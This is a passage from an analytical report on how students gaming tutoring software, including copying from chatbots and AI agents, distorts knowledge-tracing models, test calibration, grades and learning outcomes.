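In their paper, Liu and colleagues show the 5 percent results for random errors only in bar charts. *Supplementary Materials* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the code and full results. They report that losses at 50 percent were two to three times as large as at 5 percent. If that held for random errors, and the loss at 25 percent fell midway between the other two, an average loss of 15.2 percent would imply a loss of roughly 8 to 10 percent at the lowest ratio, which would be a large effect for a small amount of gaming.

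The estimate is rough because the rule behind it does not fit the hint-abuse results well. AFM's loss in the split by skill was only 1.3 times as large at 50 percent as at 5 percent, while DKT's loss in the split by student was five times as large.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the ratio counts students or records. If 5 percent refers to records, the condition resembles the MATHia logs. If it refers to students, and the program altered most of a chosen student's right answers, these simulated students gamed far more than most real students, who do it occasionally. The researchers intended the 50 percent condition as a stress test, and it is one under either interpretation.

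### How the simulated students differ from real ones

A student who guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. The simulated random errors never produce a right answer, so they lower the recorded success rate more than real guessing would. For example, a student who would have solved 80 percent of a set of problems will get about 25 percent right if she guesses on all of them, but none if the program alters all her answers.

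Also, the program can only turn right answers into wrong ones. If it picks records at random, it mostly changes the answers of students who do well, whereas real gaming is more common among students who are not learning the skill. When a student who cannot solve a problem guesses wrong, the record correctly shows that they lack the skill. But the simulation mainly produces records that understate knowledge, which are probably a small part of what gaming students leave in real logs.

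The simulated response times do not affect the results because none of the three models uses them. The paper also does not explain how the models score a hint request, which is neither right nor wrong. In simulated hint abuse, a right answer follows the hints, which assumes a system that gives credit for copying. MATHia counts the last hint as a wrong answer, so hint abuse would leave a different record there.

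The original logs already contained gaming, which is partly why Liu and colleagues chose the two datasets. They therefore compared logs containing real gaming with logs containing both real and simulated gaming, and this comparison can't be used to measure how much harm the real gaming had already done. The test data also contain real gaming, so the AUC mixes predictions about ordinary students with predictions about students who game.

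That mixture can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose ordinary students solve 70 percent of equation problems and 65 percent of table-reading problems, and every gamed answer is wrong. Students game 35 percent of the equation problems and 4 percent of the table-reading problems, the two rates that Schultz found in ASSISTments data. The logged success rates will then be about 46 percent for equations and 62 percent for tables. A model fitted to these logs will wrongly predict that an ordinary student does worse on equations than on tables, but that prediction will raise the model's AUC on a test set with the same amount of gaming. To find the harm to ordinary students, researchers would have to score the model only on those students' answers.

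The results make harm to ordinary students plausible, but the experiment did not measure it separately.

### Why AUC can miss the harm

Since AUC depends only on ranking, even widespread random errors can leave it unchanged. Let p be the chance that a student gives a right answer, and suppose that the program turns each right answer into a wrong one with the same probability r. The chance that the log shows a right answer is then

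(1 − r)p

A model that fitted the altered data perfectly would predict this lower value. Because it multiplies every p by the same number, any answer that ranked above another still does, and AUC on unaltered test data is exactly what it was before. The predictions themselves are all too low:

| True chance of a right answer | Prediction, r = 0.05 | Prediction, r = 0.25 | Prediction, r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
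| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Suppose the software moves students on when their predicted chance of a right answer reaches 0.80, one of the thresholds that Meng and colleagues applied to DKT. At r = 0.05, a student needs a true chance of 0.84 to move on. At r = 0.25, even a student who never makes a mistake gets a prediction of 0.75, so the software would keep every student practising indefinitely, with no change in AUC.

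BKT would make the opposite error. If students' answers follow the BKT model, the same random errors change two of its parameters:

new slip = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − S)

new guess = (1 − r)G

The prior and the learning probability stay the same. With r at 0.25, a slip probability of 0.1 becomes 0.325 and a guess probability of 0.2 becomes 0.15. A right answer raises the estimate of knowledge by the same amount as before, because the factor (1 − r) cancels out of the formula. A wrong answer lowers the estimate less than before. An estimate of 0.5 now falls to 0.28 before the learning step, instead of 0.11.

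A student who makes mistakes at the start can therefore pass too soon. With a prior of 0.5 and a learning probability of 0.1, a student who begins with a wrong answer originally needed three right answers to reach 0.95, but would need only two at r = 0.5. The effect is small at r = 0.05, where the estimate after the wrong answer is 0.15 instead of 0.11. Developers who cap slip at 0.3 would get a different result at the higher ratios, because other parameters would have to account for the extra wrong answers.

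The same altered records could therefore keep students practising too long in a system that uses predicted answers and let them stop too early in one that uses BKT's estimate of knowledge. A researcher could detect the first problem by comparing the average prediction with the share of right answers in the test data. To detect the second, they would need to count how many students stop practising before they have the skill and how many continue after they have it, as Doroudi and Brunskill did for slow and fast learners. Liu and colleagues leave mastery estimates and recommendations to future work.

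### What else could have lowered AUC

If random errors spread evenly over the data preserve the ranking, something else must explain the large losses in the simulation. This is clearest with AFM, because its inputs are the student, the skill and the number of earlier attempts, and turning right answers into wrong ones changes none of these. AFM's formula cannot reproduce (1 − r)p exactly, so its ranking might shift a little, but far too little to explain a 28 percent loss.

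The errors may have been concentrated in certain students. AFM would then estimate a low general ability for those students and apply it to their unaltered answers in the test data. This can happen only in the split by skill, where the same students appear in both the training and test data. In the split by student, AFM has no ability estimate for the students it is tested on. AFM lost more accuracy in the split by skill, which is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, much of AFM's loss comes from worse predictions about the simulated gamers themselves.

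Small samples are another possible cause. The Cognitive Tutor data come from 59 students, so a fifth is about 12 people. Some skills already have little training data, and random errors remove right answers from it, which makes the fitted values less reliable. A platform with a million students would have less of this problem but would still have the systematic error.

BKT and DKT have a further weakness because they predict a student's next answer from earlier ones. Some of the wrong answers in the training data are added errors, so the models learn to give wrong answers less weight. The test data does not contain these added errors, so the learned weighting can change the ranking of students with different histories. This may explain why DKT's losses were large in both splits.

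The paper describes turning right answers into wrong ones, but its summary table refers only to flipping correctness labels, which could also include turning wrong answers into right ones. In that case, the chance of a recorded right answer would be r + (1 − 2r)p, where r is the share of labels flipped and p is the original chance of a right answer. Flipping 5 or 25 percent of labels this way would also preserve the ranking. At 50 percent, every answer would have the same chance of being recorded as right, whatever the student knew, so a model could learn nothing from the labels. Two-way flipping could therefore explain a collapse in accuracy at 50 percent, but not a large loss at 5 percent.

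A working system may also lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to gaming. *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* examines how models become less accurate as they age and students change, and gives the learning losses of the COVID-19 pandemic as an extreme example. A fall in AUC from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence that students have started to game more.

### Rapid guessing and the statistics of test questions

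Test developers face a similar problem when they pilot questions on people who have nothing to gain from a good score. They describe each question with a few shared values, much as BKT describes each skill. A common model of this kind, the three-parameter logistic model, gives the chance of a right answer as

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the examinee's ability, on a scale where the average is usually 0 and the standard deviation 1. The question's difficulty is b, and its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability near that difficulty. The chance that someone of very low ability answers correctly is c. Developers estimate a, b and c from a calibration group and then use them to score other people, so one group's guessing can change another group's scores.

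Rapid guessing usually makes a question look harder than it is. If 80 percent of examinees can solve a question with four options, and a random tenth of all examinees guess instead, the share of correct answers falls from 80 to about 75 percent. The effect is larger on easy questions, because a guess there replaces an answer that would probably have been correct.

Van Barneveld (2003), in *The Effects of Examinee Motivation on Multiple-Choice Item Parameter Estimates*, simulated examinees who stopped trying partway through a test. The test had 50 questions, each with a discrimination of 1.5, a difficulty of 0 and a guessing parameter (c) of 0.2. Every examinee began attentively, but after each question could start guessing at random or stop answering, and none returned to working seriously. Examinees were more likely to stop trying when the questions were hard for them. The probabilities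 of these changes came from an earlier study of army recruits taking a test that did not count.

She ran the simulation 100 times with groups of 500 and 2,000 examinees. When everyone stayed attentive, the estimates were close to the true values, apart from a small error in discrimination in the smaller groups. With poorly motivated examinees, difficulty estimates were up to 0.45 too high, mostly for questions late in the test, and discrimination estimates were generally too low, by up to 0.4. Errors were smaller in the larger groups, but the estimates still missed the true values, which supports the point that more data alone cannot remove contamination.

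Overestimating the difficulty of questions favours later examinees who try, because they appear to have solved harder questions than they did and the model overestimates their ability. If every question had the largest error of 0.45 and the other values were correct, a serious examinee of average ability would score nearly half a standard deviation too high. All serious examinees would gain equally, so more of them would reach a fixed pass mark, but their ranking would stay the same. A comparison of ranks, like AUC, would therefore miss the change.

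Low discrimination also makes a question look less informative, so an adaptive test, which chooses each question to learn as much as possible about the examinee, may stop using it. Van Barneveld notes that such a test may also ask more questions than it needs to reach a given precision. Examinees who try then answer extra questions because of other people's low effort, just as an ordinary student may get extra practice when gaming raises a tutor's guess parameter.

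Her results show the bias under severe conditions. She scored every omitted answer as wrong, the harshest treatment available, and gave all the questions the same properties. The direction of the bias varied even within her simulation. In the smaller groups, discrimination estimates were up to 0.25 too high for questions after the thirtieth. She suggests that few simulated examinees were still answering those questions correctly, so the estimates depended more on the fitting program's assumptions.

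Later studies disagreed about whether rapid guessing raises or lowers estimates of a question's discrimination, meaning how well it separates strong examinees from weak ones. Much depends on who guesses. Suppose strong examinees solve a question 90 percent of the time and weak ones 60 percent, and a guess succeeds a quarter of the time. If a fifth of each group guesses, the rates become 77 and 53 percent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, so the question appears to discriminate less. If a fifth of the weak examinees guess and none of the strong ones do, the rates are 90 and 53 percent. The gap grows to 37 points, and the question appears to discriminate more. The number of guesses, their position in the test and the true properties of the question can also change the result.

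Simulations of tutoring may also produce effects in opposite directions depending on whether they assign gaming to students at random or mostly to weak students, even if the amount of gaming is the same.

### How much rapid guessing lowers group scores

Real tests offer better evidence about scores than about the properties of questions. Rios, Deng and Ihlenfeldt (2022), in *To What Degree Does Rapid Guessing Distort Aggregated Test Scores?*, combined 25 studies of tests with little or no consequence for test-takers. Across 443,264 examinees, 28.3 percent guessed rapidly at least once, but only 6.9 percent of answers were rapid guesses. As with gaming in tutoring, the share of people involved is several times the share of records affected.

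Twenty of the studies compared a group's average score before and after researchers removed rapid guesses or the people who made them. Rapid guessing lowered the average by 0.13 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.18). Rios and colleagues compare this with the 0.29 standard deviations that American students gain in science in an average school year, so the distortion equals almost half a year of progress. An older figure of 0.59 standard deviations comes from comparing tests that count with tests that don't, though it is often cited as the effect of low effort.

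Results vary widely around the average of 0.13, partly because studies use different methods. Removing whole examinees gave an effect 0.16 standard deviations larger than removing single answers. Examinees who guess are often less able, so leaving them out raises the average score even if guessing had not lowered their scores. Results also depend on how researchers identify guesses. Rules based on the fastest share of responses flagged 6.2 percent of answers, while fixed limits of a few seconds flagged 2.7 percent.

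The meta-analysis compares a group's average score with and without its own rapid guesses, so the 0.13 describes how far guessers pull down their own group's average. It does not estimate how much a serious examinee's score changes when developers calibrate questions on other people's guesses. Of the two testing studies, only van Barneveld's examines that effect, and her examinees were simulated.

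Lower averages can still mislead people who compare groups. Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values*, cite research on PISA, the international school survey, which found more rapid guessing among boys than among girls of the same ability. Accounting for it shifted the estimated gap in boys' favour by up to 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.40 in science. Rates of rapid guessing range from under 1 percent of answers in some surveys to nearly 20 percent in others. Researchers can correct for it in several ways, some of which also apply to tutoring logs.

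### Where the parallel with tutoring fails

A test normally offers no hints, feedback or second attempts, so an examinee who doesn't try will mostly give wrong answers. Every test behind the 0.13 estimate used multiple-choice questions, where a guess has a known chance of success. In a tutor, a student can copy the answer from the last hint or keep trying until one works, so the record can overstate what the student knows. Research on tests provides little evidence about that error, though it provides a good deal about records that understate knowledge.

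The people who supply the data also differ more from the people who receive the scores in testing than in tutoring. Test developers may pilot a question with volunteers who have no reason to try, then use it in an exam that decides who graduates. A tutoring company usually fits its model to one year's students and applies it to similar students the next year, some of whom will also game. The fitted values may then predict the whole group quite well but still be wrong for the students who don't game. A test developer can discover the problem when motivated examinees do much better than the pilot predicted, but a tutoring company may see no such difference.

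The testing models also assume that ability stays the same during the test, so they have no counterpart to a tutor's shared learning rate, which gaming can lower.

Most of the tests in this research also give everyone the same number of questions. A tutor with a mastery threshold instead gives each student problems until their estimated skill reaches the threshold, so some students contribute more records than others. If the system marks gamed answers wrong, the student's estimate stays low, and they get more exercises and add more gamed answers to the log. If it marks copied answers right, the student soon reaches the threshold and leaves only a few records. The amount of contamination therefore depends partly on the scoring rule, even when two students start out gaming equally often.

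## When gaming earns credit and when it costs the student

Whether gaming helps a student also depends on the software's scoring rule and on what the teacher rewards. Liu and colleagues warn that gaming can earn higher scores than honest work. But a student who clicks through problems for a whole lesson can end up with a low skill estimate and more problems to do.

### Four rewards besides learning

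Apart from knowledge, a student can get four things from a tutoring system:

- completion credit, meaning points or a grade for finishing the assigned problems;
- a mastery label, the system's record that the student knows a skill;
- faster progress to the next lesson or the end of the homework;
- attention, such as extra hints, easier problems or a visit from the teacher.

The same behaviour can earn a student one kind of credit and lose him another. A student who clicks to the last hint on every step in MATHia finishes each problem quickly, which is enough if his teacher grades completion. But MATHia counts the last hint as a wrong answer, so he gets no mastery label and the software gives him more problems. His teacher may notice that he is stuck and come to help. If he copies from a classmate instead, he gets the label and moves on, and the teacher has no reason to check on him.

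Fast progress can be a poor guide to how well a student is working. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students on a mathematics practice platform. Students with an AI tutor that helped them work through their mistakes progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions than students without it, but they answered more accurately. A teacher who gave credit for the number of questions attempted would have favored the less accurate group.

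### What three scoring rules reward

Suppose an honest student solves 80 percent of problems and takes 60 seconds on each, while a guesser picks an option at random in 5 seconds. The table shows their average results under three common rules.

| Scoring rule | Guesser, two options | Guesser, four options | Honest student |
|---|---|---|---|
| a point for finishing each of ten problems | 10 points, 50 seconds | 10 points, 50 seconds | 10 points, 600 seconds |
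| a point for each right first answer without hints, ten problems | 5 points, 50 seconds | 2.5 points, 50 seconds | 8 points, 600 seconds |
| three right answers in a row | 14 problems, 70 seconds | 84 problems, 420 seconds | 4.8 problems, 286 seconds |

Giving credit for finishing problems always favours students who guess. Some systems require a right answer before the student can go on, but this helps little with multiple-choice questions. A student who tries the four options in turn needs 2.5 attempts on average, so he still finishes ten problems in about two minutes.

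Credit for a right first answer favours the honest student as long as everyone gets the same ten problems. But if students can keep earning points on new problems, a student who guesses among four options earns 3 points a minute, while the honest student earns 0.8.

The figures for three in a row come from a short calculation. If p is the chance of a right answer, a student needs 1/p problems on average to get one right. To extend a run by one, the student must answer one more problem correctly, and a wrong answer sends them back to the start. The average number of problems for three in a row works out as

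1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³

A student who guesses at random needs an average of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 problems to get three correct in a row when each problem has two options. With four options, the student needs 4 + 16 + 64 = 84, six times as many. Typed answers stop guessing almost completely, since a student with a 1 in 100 chance of guessing correctly would need about a million problems.

The honest student's advantage over the four-option guesser depends on how fast the guesser answers and how many problems the honest student can solve. If a guess takes 3 seconds instead of 5, the guesser finishes first, in 252 seconds. Even at 5 seconds a guess, a student who solves half the problems needs 14 of them, or 840 seconds, twice as long as guessing. A student who solves two-thirds takes about as long as the guesser. The rule therefore makes gaming most attractive to students who find the material hard. The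 calculation leaves out learning, though. A student who works honestly should get more answers right as she goes along, while a guesser's chances stay the same.

### When gaming prevents mastery

Counting hints as errors can make gaming slower than honest work. In the earlier example of a skill with a prior of 0.3, a student who clicks through to the last hint on every problem gets every problem marked wrong. The estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.15 after the first problem and 0.12 after the second, then settles at about 0.11. At that level the drop after each wrong answer cancels the rise from the learning step, so the estimate never reaches 0.95 if the student keeps working this way.

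Data from a public high school in Quezon City, in the Philippines, fit this pattern. Observers recorded gaming and signs of emotion while 116 students aged 12 to 14 used a Cognitive Tutor lesson on scatterplots for 80 minutes. The researchers counted a skill as mastered after three right answers in a row, and called it "wheel spinning" when a student tried ten problems on a skill without mastering it. The average student was wheel spinning on 37 percent of skills. Among the 106 students who completed at least 60 problems, those who gamed more also failed to reach mastery more often, with a correlation of 0.44 after controlling for pre-test scores.

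This correlation has at least three possible explanations. The scoring rule alone may keep students who game from being credited with mastery, because hint requests and wrong guesses break a run of right answers even if the student knows the skill. Gaming may also prevent students from learning the skill. Or students may get stuck first and start gaming because honest attempts aren't working.

The researchers favoured the last explanation. They used a program that infers causes from which correlations disappear when other variables are held constant, and it placed gaming after wheel spinning. This is weak evidence because the method can go wrong if an important variable is missing, and the observers' notes did not show whether a student gamed before or after getting stuck on a particular skill. All three explanations could be partly true, but in each case gaming did not bring these students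 a quick mastery label.

The same students may still have earned credit if their teacher graded by the number of problems completed, since each copied answer finished a problem. A student who is already stuck loses little by gaming under such a rule, because honest work isn't earning credit either.

### Gaming and later learning

Students who game tend to learn less, in the 2004 classrooms and in the ASSISTments data that Gong and colleagues studied. Gaming may not be the cause, since the most frequent gamers in 2004 had already done badly on the pre-test. If well-prepared students rarely game and average 80 on a final test, while poorly prepared students often game and average 50, frequent gamers will score lower even if gaming has no effect.

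Adjusting for the pre-test removes only part of this problem. A short test measures knowledge imperfectly, and it does not measure boredom, tiredness or dislike of the subject, any of which could lead a student both to game and to learn little. The evidence also varies with the detector, perhaps because some flagged students are studying the solutions they clicked through to.

A convincing experiment would give randomly chosen students an easier way to avoid the work, then compare all the students on an exam where that option was unavailable. Researchers have since run such experiments with generative AI.

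### Answers supplied by generative AI

Copying from a chatbot is more like copying from a classmate than like hint abuse. The help comes from outside the software, and using it is cheating rather than gaming if the teacher has forbidden it. Copying from a chatbot probably makes the system overestimate a student's knowledge more than any other behaviour discussed so far, because the chatbot's answer is usually right and the system logs it as the student's first unaided attempt. Random guesses, by contrast, are usually wrong, and a system can give less credit for an answer that follows its last hint.

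Generative AI makes the three-in-a-row rule easy to beat, even when students must type their answers. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites tests in which two Chinese models correctly answered around 90 percent of questions from school homework and practice exams. At that rate, a student who copies the answers needs 3.7 problems on average to get three in a row right. If copying a question and its answer takes 20 seconds, the student finishes in 74 seconds, compared with 286 seconds for an honest student.

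Copied answers can also change the values the system uses for other students. In the example above, 30 percent of students know the skill at the start. If a random fifth of students gave every exercise to a chatbot that made no mistakes, about 44 percent would seem to know it. If the fitted prior rose to 44 percent, an ordinary student would pass after two right answers instead of three.

The best-known experiment on the cost to the student is by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems with no books or computers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions for the practice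 period:

- textbooks and notes only;
- a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, much like ChatGPT;
- the same model with each problem's solution and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

| Condition | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| chatbot that gives hints | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127 percent and had no detectable effect on exam scores. Since both groups had laptops and the same underlying model, the harm probably came from how the plain version gave help.

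Students with the plain chatbot appear to have copied from it. In the chat logs, they most often just asked for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly made the same request, the chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable extra effect on the matching exam problems. If students had studied the faulty solutions, the errors should have reappeared in the exam. The students who used the chatbot also didn't think they had learned less.

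Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 points and lowered exam scores by about 5, so using it would have lowered the average grade only if the exam carried more than 72 percent of the combined weight. With equal weights, the average student would have got a higher grade despite learning less.

The experiment took place at one school and measured only immediate learning, because the exam came straight after practice. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 students in a Chinese county for up to 30 months, comparing score changes among students who started using generative AI with those among students who never did. After six months of use, homework scores were 18 percent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. The exam losses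 were concentrated among the 81 percent of users who finished homework much faster than even the fastest students without AI, while users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

These students chose when to start using AI, and the comparison assumes that, without AI, their scores would have followed the same path as non-users' scores. A student who was already losing interest in school might start outsourcing homework for that reason, and the estimated effect of AI would then include some decline that AI did not cause. The estimated loss is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations of the monthly average score, or roughly half that when measured against the spread within single subjects. The effect is in the same direction as in the Turkish experiment, which does not have this selection problem.

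AI help can improve learning. In a randomised experiment on essay writing, Reyes found that students who had been given access to AI wrote better essays without it a week later. The gains were larger for students who used it to explain concepts. Students who had it generate text wrote better essays at first, but they lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

### Evidence from an adaptive system

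Data from ALEKS, an adaptive mathematics system that more than four million students use each year, show how far unsupervised answers can differ from what students know. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27 percent in college, 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school. It did not detectably change in fifth grade.

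They then looked at a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. They used only questions that the system had assigned at random, so that its choice of questions would not distort the results. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a right answer on word problems fell by 25 percent on supervised tests and rose by 85 percent on unsupervised ones.

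Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students had solved 80 percent of word problems before, these changes would mean a fall to about 75 percent with supervision and a rise to about 88 percent without it. The 75 percent figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 69 to just under 80 percent.

Scores that fall under supervision and rise without it are hard to explain except by outside help. But Rismanchian and colleagues could not observe AI use, and the practice data and the placement data come from different groups of students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that the system may give students mastery credit for knowledge they do not have. Those students would progress faster but miss the practice that the system would otherwise have assigned.

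### From copied answers to whole courses

Lane (2026), in *AIED's Unfinished Mission*, argues that students can now complete most standard homework with a simple prompt, so educational software must give them reasons to choose the harder path. He calls this problem the "effortless bypass dilemma" and treats it as an extension of gaming. He also points out that assessing only the finished product rewards students for skipping the work. Lane presents no new study, but he describes randomised experiments in which people who had practised with AI solved fewer problems and gave up more often once they lost access to it. The effect was concentrated among those who had asked the AI for direct solutions. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this pattern could partly reflect differences between them.

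A student using a chatbot still has to copy each question and answer. AI agents remove that step by operating websites on their own. By August 2025, a reading list from the University of Missouri System (2025) included an item on using ChatGPT's agent mode to complete online homework. In February 2026, developer Advait Paliwal released Einstein, an agent that connects to the course platform Canvas and, according to AI Agent Store's *Education & Learning Weekly AI News* (2026), can do everything a student does in a course.

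A journalist tried Einstein on a free online statistics course. The agent finished all eight modules and seven quizzes in less than an hour and earned a perfect score, though it took one quiz 15 times. The course allowed unlimited attempts, so the agent could recover from its mistakes, just as a student could keep guessing until an answer worked.

In August 2026 the *New York Times* reported that some American students were handing entire online courses over to AI agents. Internet Info Agency's *U.S. Students Use AI Agents to Attend Classes, Sparking Education Concerns* (2026) lists quizzes, lecture videos, essays and discussion forums among the agents' tasks. This Week in Startups' *AI Agents Cheating on College Tests* (2026) says the problem mainly affects courses that students take on their own schedule. In November, The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) described another agent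 that completes and submits college homework automatically.

These cases show that agents can earn completion credit and quiz marks for a student who has done none of the work. They don't show how many students use agents, and nearly all concern college courses, whereas most gaming data come from school tutoring systems. An agent's records would be worse training data than a gaming student's because they contain no information about the student.

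### When one student's credit costs another

When a mastery label is shown only to the student and used only by the software, a student who earns one in fractions by copying answers takes nothing directly from his classmates. They can earn the same label, because the number of labels isn't limited. The same is true of a grade with a fixed standard, such as an A for everyone who scores 90. The student who copies may still harm his classmates by contaminating the training data, or harm himself by moving on too soon.

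When students are graded against each other, gaming can put those who don't game at a disadvantage. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2026) describes a programming exam that 52 Turkish university students took in a computer laboratory. Akçapınar flagged 23 students who had repeatedly copied text, right-clicked or left the exam window, all of which the rules prohibited. Thirteen of the flagged students scored 80 or more, while none of the other 29 scored above 76. If the course had graded on a curve and given an A to the top quarter, all 13 A grades would have gone to flagged students.

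The flags don't prove cheating, but the flagged students had opened about half as many course pages as the others in the first eight weeks, which makes their high scores more surprising. If outside help explains the scores, some honest students graded on a curve would have missed an A that they would have earned under a fixed standard of, say, 75.

Undeserved homework credit matters less when a supervised exam determines students' ranking. In the Chinese county, entrance exams sort students into high schools and decide college admission. Students who used AI had higher homework scores, but after about two years of use they scored 24 percent lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18 percent lower on the college one. Their homework scores didn't displace other students, and their lower exam scores would have improved the relative position of students who didn't use AI. The strongest students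 also lost the most, with a loss of 24 percent for the top third and 16 percent for the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*.

A student who gets into College Algebra by using a chatbot's answers on the placement test may then fail the course because he was not ready for it. Other students lose out directly only if places are limited or if the instructor slows down to help those who are behind.

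If a teacher divides 45 minutes equally among six students on a list of those who are struggling, each gets seven and a half minutes. If three more students are on the list because they clicked through their hints, each gets five. This is unfair to the original six only if the other three don't need help, and students who game often do lack the skill. Copied answers create the opposite problem by keeping a student who needs help off the list, so the other students get more of the teacher's time and the one who copied gets none.

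Teachers' responses to copying can also harm honest students. *Online exams are now a waste of time* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has given up on homework grades because of AI. Without them, a student who works steadily but does badly in exams loses a way of earning marks. Employers may also trust online students' qualifications less. 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework* quotes a warning that this would hurt people who study online because they work full time, raise families or can't get to a classroom.

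## Which students game, and how far the choice is theirs

How a school should respond to gaming depends partly on why students do it. A student may be able to solve the problems but click through the hints because it is quicker. He gets the completion credit that his classmates work for, and his records may distort the software's estimates of what his classmates know. If most gaming is like this, the students who game are to blame, and their classmates need protection from them.

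Another student has a lesson with unclear instructions and unhelpful hints. She has tried, but the only way she can find to reach the next problem is to click through to the answer. Most of the blame lies with the people who wrote or assigned the lesson. She needs protection, because she moves on without the skill and may be punished as well.

Both accounts can be true of different students, or of one student on different days. Either way, ordinary students need protection from contaminated data, because a student's motives don't affect the fitted parameters. The accounts differ in what they imply the school or developer owes the student who games. Evidence about the causes of gaming helps show how often each account applies.

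### Differences between lessons

The same student may game a lot in one lesson and hardly at all in the next. In *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues compared how well the lesson and the student each predicted the amount of gaming in Cognitive Tutor lessons. In the middle-school tutor, the lesson explained 55 percent of the variation and the student explained 16 percent. In the algebra tutor, each explained 18 percent. The student figures probably overstate the student's role, because there were far more students than lessons and therefore more room to fit chance variation.

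To find out what made the difference, the researchers coded about twenty algebra lessons on 79 features, such as the reading level of the hints and the number of steps in a problem. A gaming detector labelled about 1.2 million student actions. The researchers then grouped features that tended to occur together into six factors.

One group of lesson features explained 29 percent of the differences in gaming between lessons. Lessons with more gaming tended to have toolbar icons that were hard to understand, the same number standing for two different quantities, and hints that referred to abstract principles and did little for students' later performance. Adding two more features raised the share explained to 56 percent. Students gamed more when a lesson did not make clear where to start, and less when it was an equation-solving lesson.

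The 56 percent is not directly comparable with the variation that student traits explain, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as more than five times as large. It is a share of the differences between lessons, and in the algebra tutor those differences made up only 18 percent of the variation in how much students gamed. The lesson features would therefore account for about a tenth of that variation (0.56 × 0.18). The figures for student traits come mostly from short questionnaires, which miss much of what distinguishes one student from another. It is fairer to compare all the variation between lessons with all the variation between students. By that measure, lessons matter much more than students in the middle-school tutor and about as much in the algebra tutor.

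The list of features is also less certain than the percentage suggests. If none of the 79 were related to gaming, about four would still pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. One feature in the factor, a flaw in the hints, makes little sense as a cause because it was associated with less gaming. Baker and colleagues attributed this to a single lesson that had the flaw and that students rarely gamed. In his retrospective, Baker described an experiment then under way, in which his group had redesigned a tutor to remove the suspect features. Such an experiment could show whether those features cause gaming.

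The 2009 article on these lessons reported that students gamed more when the problems had no story text. *Erratum for Educational Software Features that Encourage and Discourage "Gaming the System"*, by Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues, traced this to an analysis error that had reversed the result. Students had gamed those lessons less than the lack of text would predict. Among lessons with at least some text, those with less text still tended to have more gaming.

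### The same mathematics in two designs

An experiment gives stronger evidence that design matters. In *Gaming and confrustion explain learning advantages for a math digital learning game*, Richey, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed a study of Decimal Point, a digital game that teaches decimals to fifth and sixth graders. In the study, 81 students played the game and 93 worked through the same mathematics on a plain screen. Both versions marked answers immediately and required a right answer before the student could go on, so students could keep trying answers in either version.

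While students solved problems, a detector estimated the average probability that they were gaming the system at 0.14 in the game version and 0.27 in the plain version. When they had to choose an explanation of their answer from a list after each problem, the estimates were 0.22 and 0.30. The researchers had assigned students to the two versions, so the gap cannot have arisen because students inclined to game the system chose the plain one.

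Students who played the game also did better on later tests, but this advantage disappeared when Richey and colleagues controlled for gaming. The result fits the idea that the game taught more because students gamed it less, but doesn't prove this, since a student who found the task interesting might both game less and learn more.

During problem solving, the detectors found slightly more confusion and frustration in the game (0.18 compared with 0.15), so the game did not reduce gaming by making the problems less frustrating. Perhaps students put up with difficulty more readily when they enjoy something else about the task. The two interfaces may also produce different logs even when students have the same intentions. For example, hitting gophers in the right order may leave fewer quick repeated answers than filling in boxes. The researchers trained the detectors on labelled examples from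 both versions, which makes this less likely to explain the whole gap.

### Frustration, goals and dislike of the software

Teachers tend to explain gaming by the student's state of mind. In a survey of 18 teachers who used ASSISTments, Baker and colleagues offered 13 reasons and asked for the three most likely. Twelve teachers chose frustration, eleven chose a lack of drive, and nine chose performance goals, meaning that the student cares more about doing well than about learning. Nobody chose dislike of computers, and eleven teachers ruled it out.

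Baker, Roll and colleagues, in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, gave a questionnaire to 102 middle-school students and used a detector to estimate how often each gamed in the way associated with poor learning. This gaming was not correlated with performance goals (0.00), nor was it linked to anxiety about computers or the tutor. Students who gamed more tended to like computers less (a correlation of −0.19) and the tutor less (−0.20), but these links are weak, each accounting for about 4 percent of the variation.

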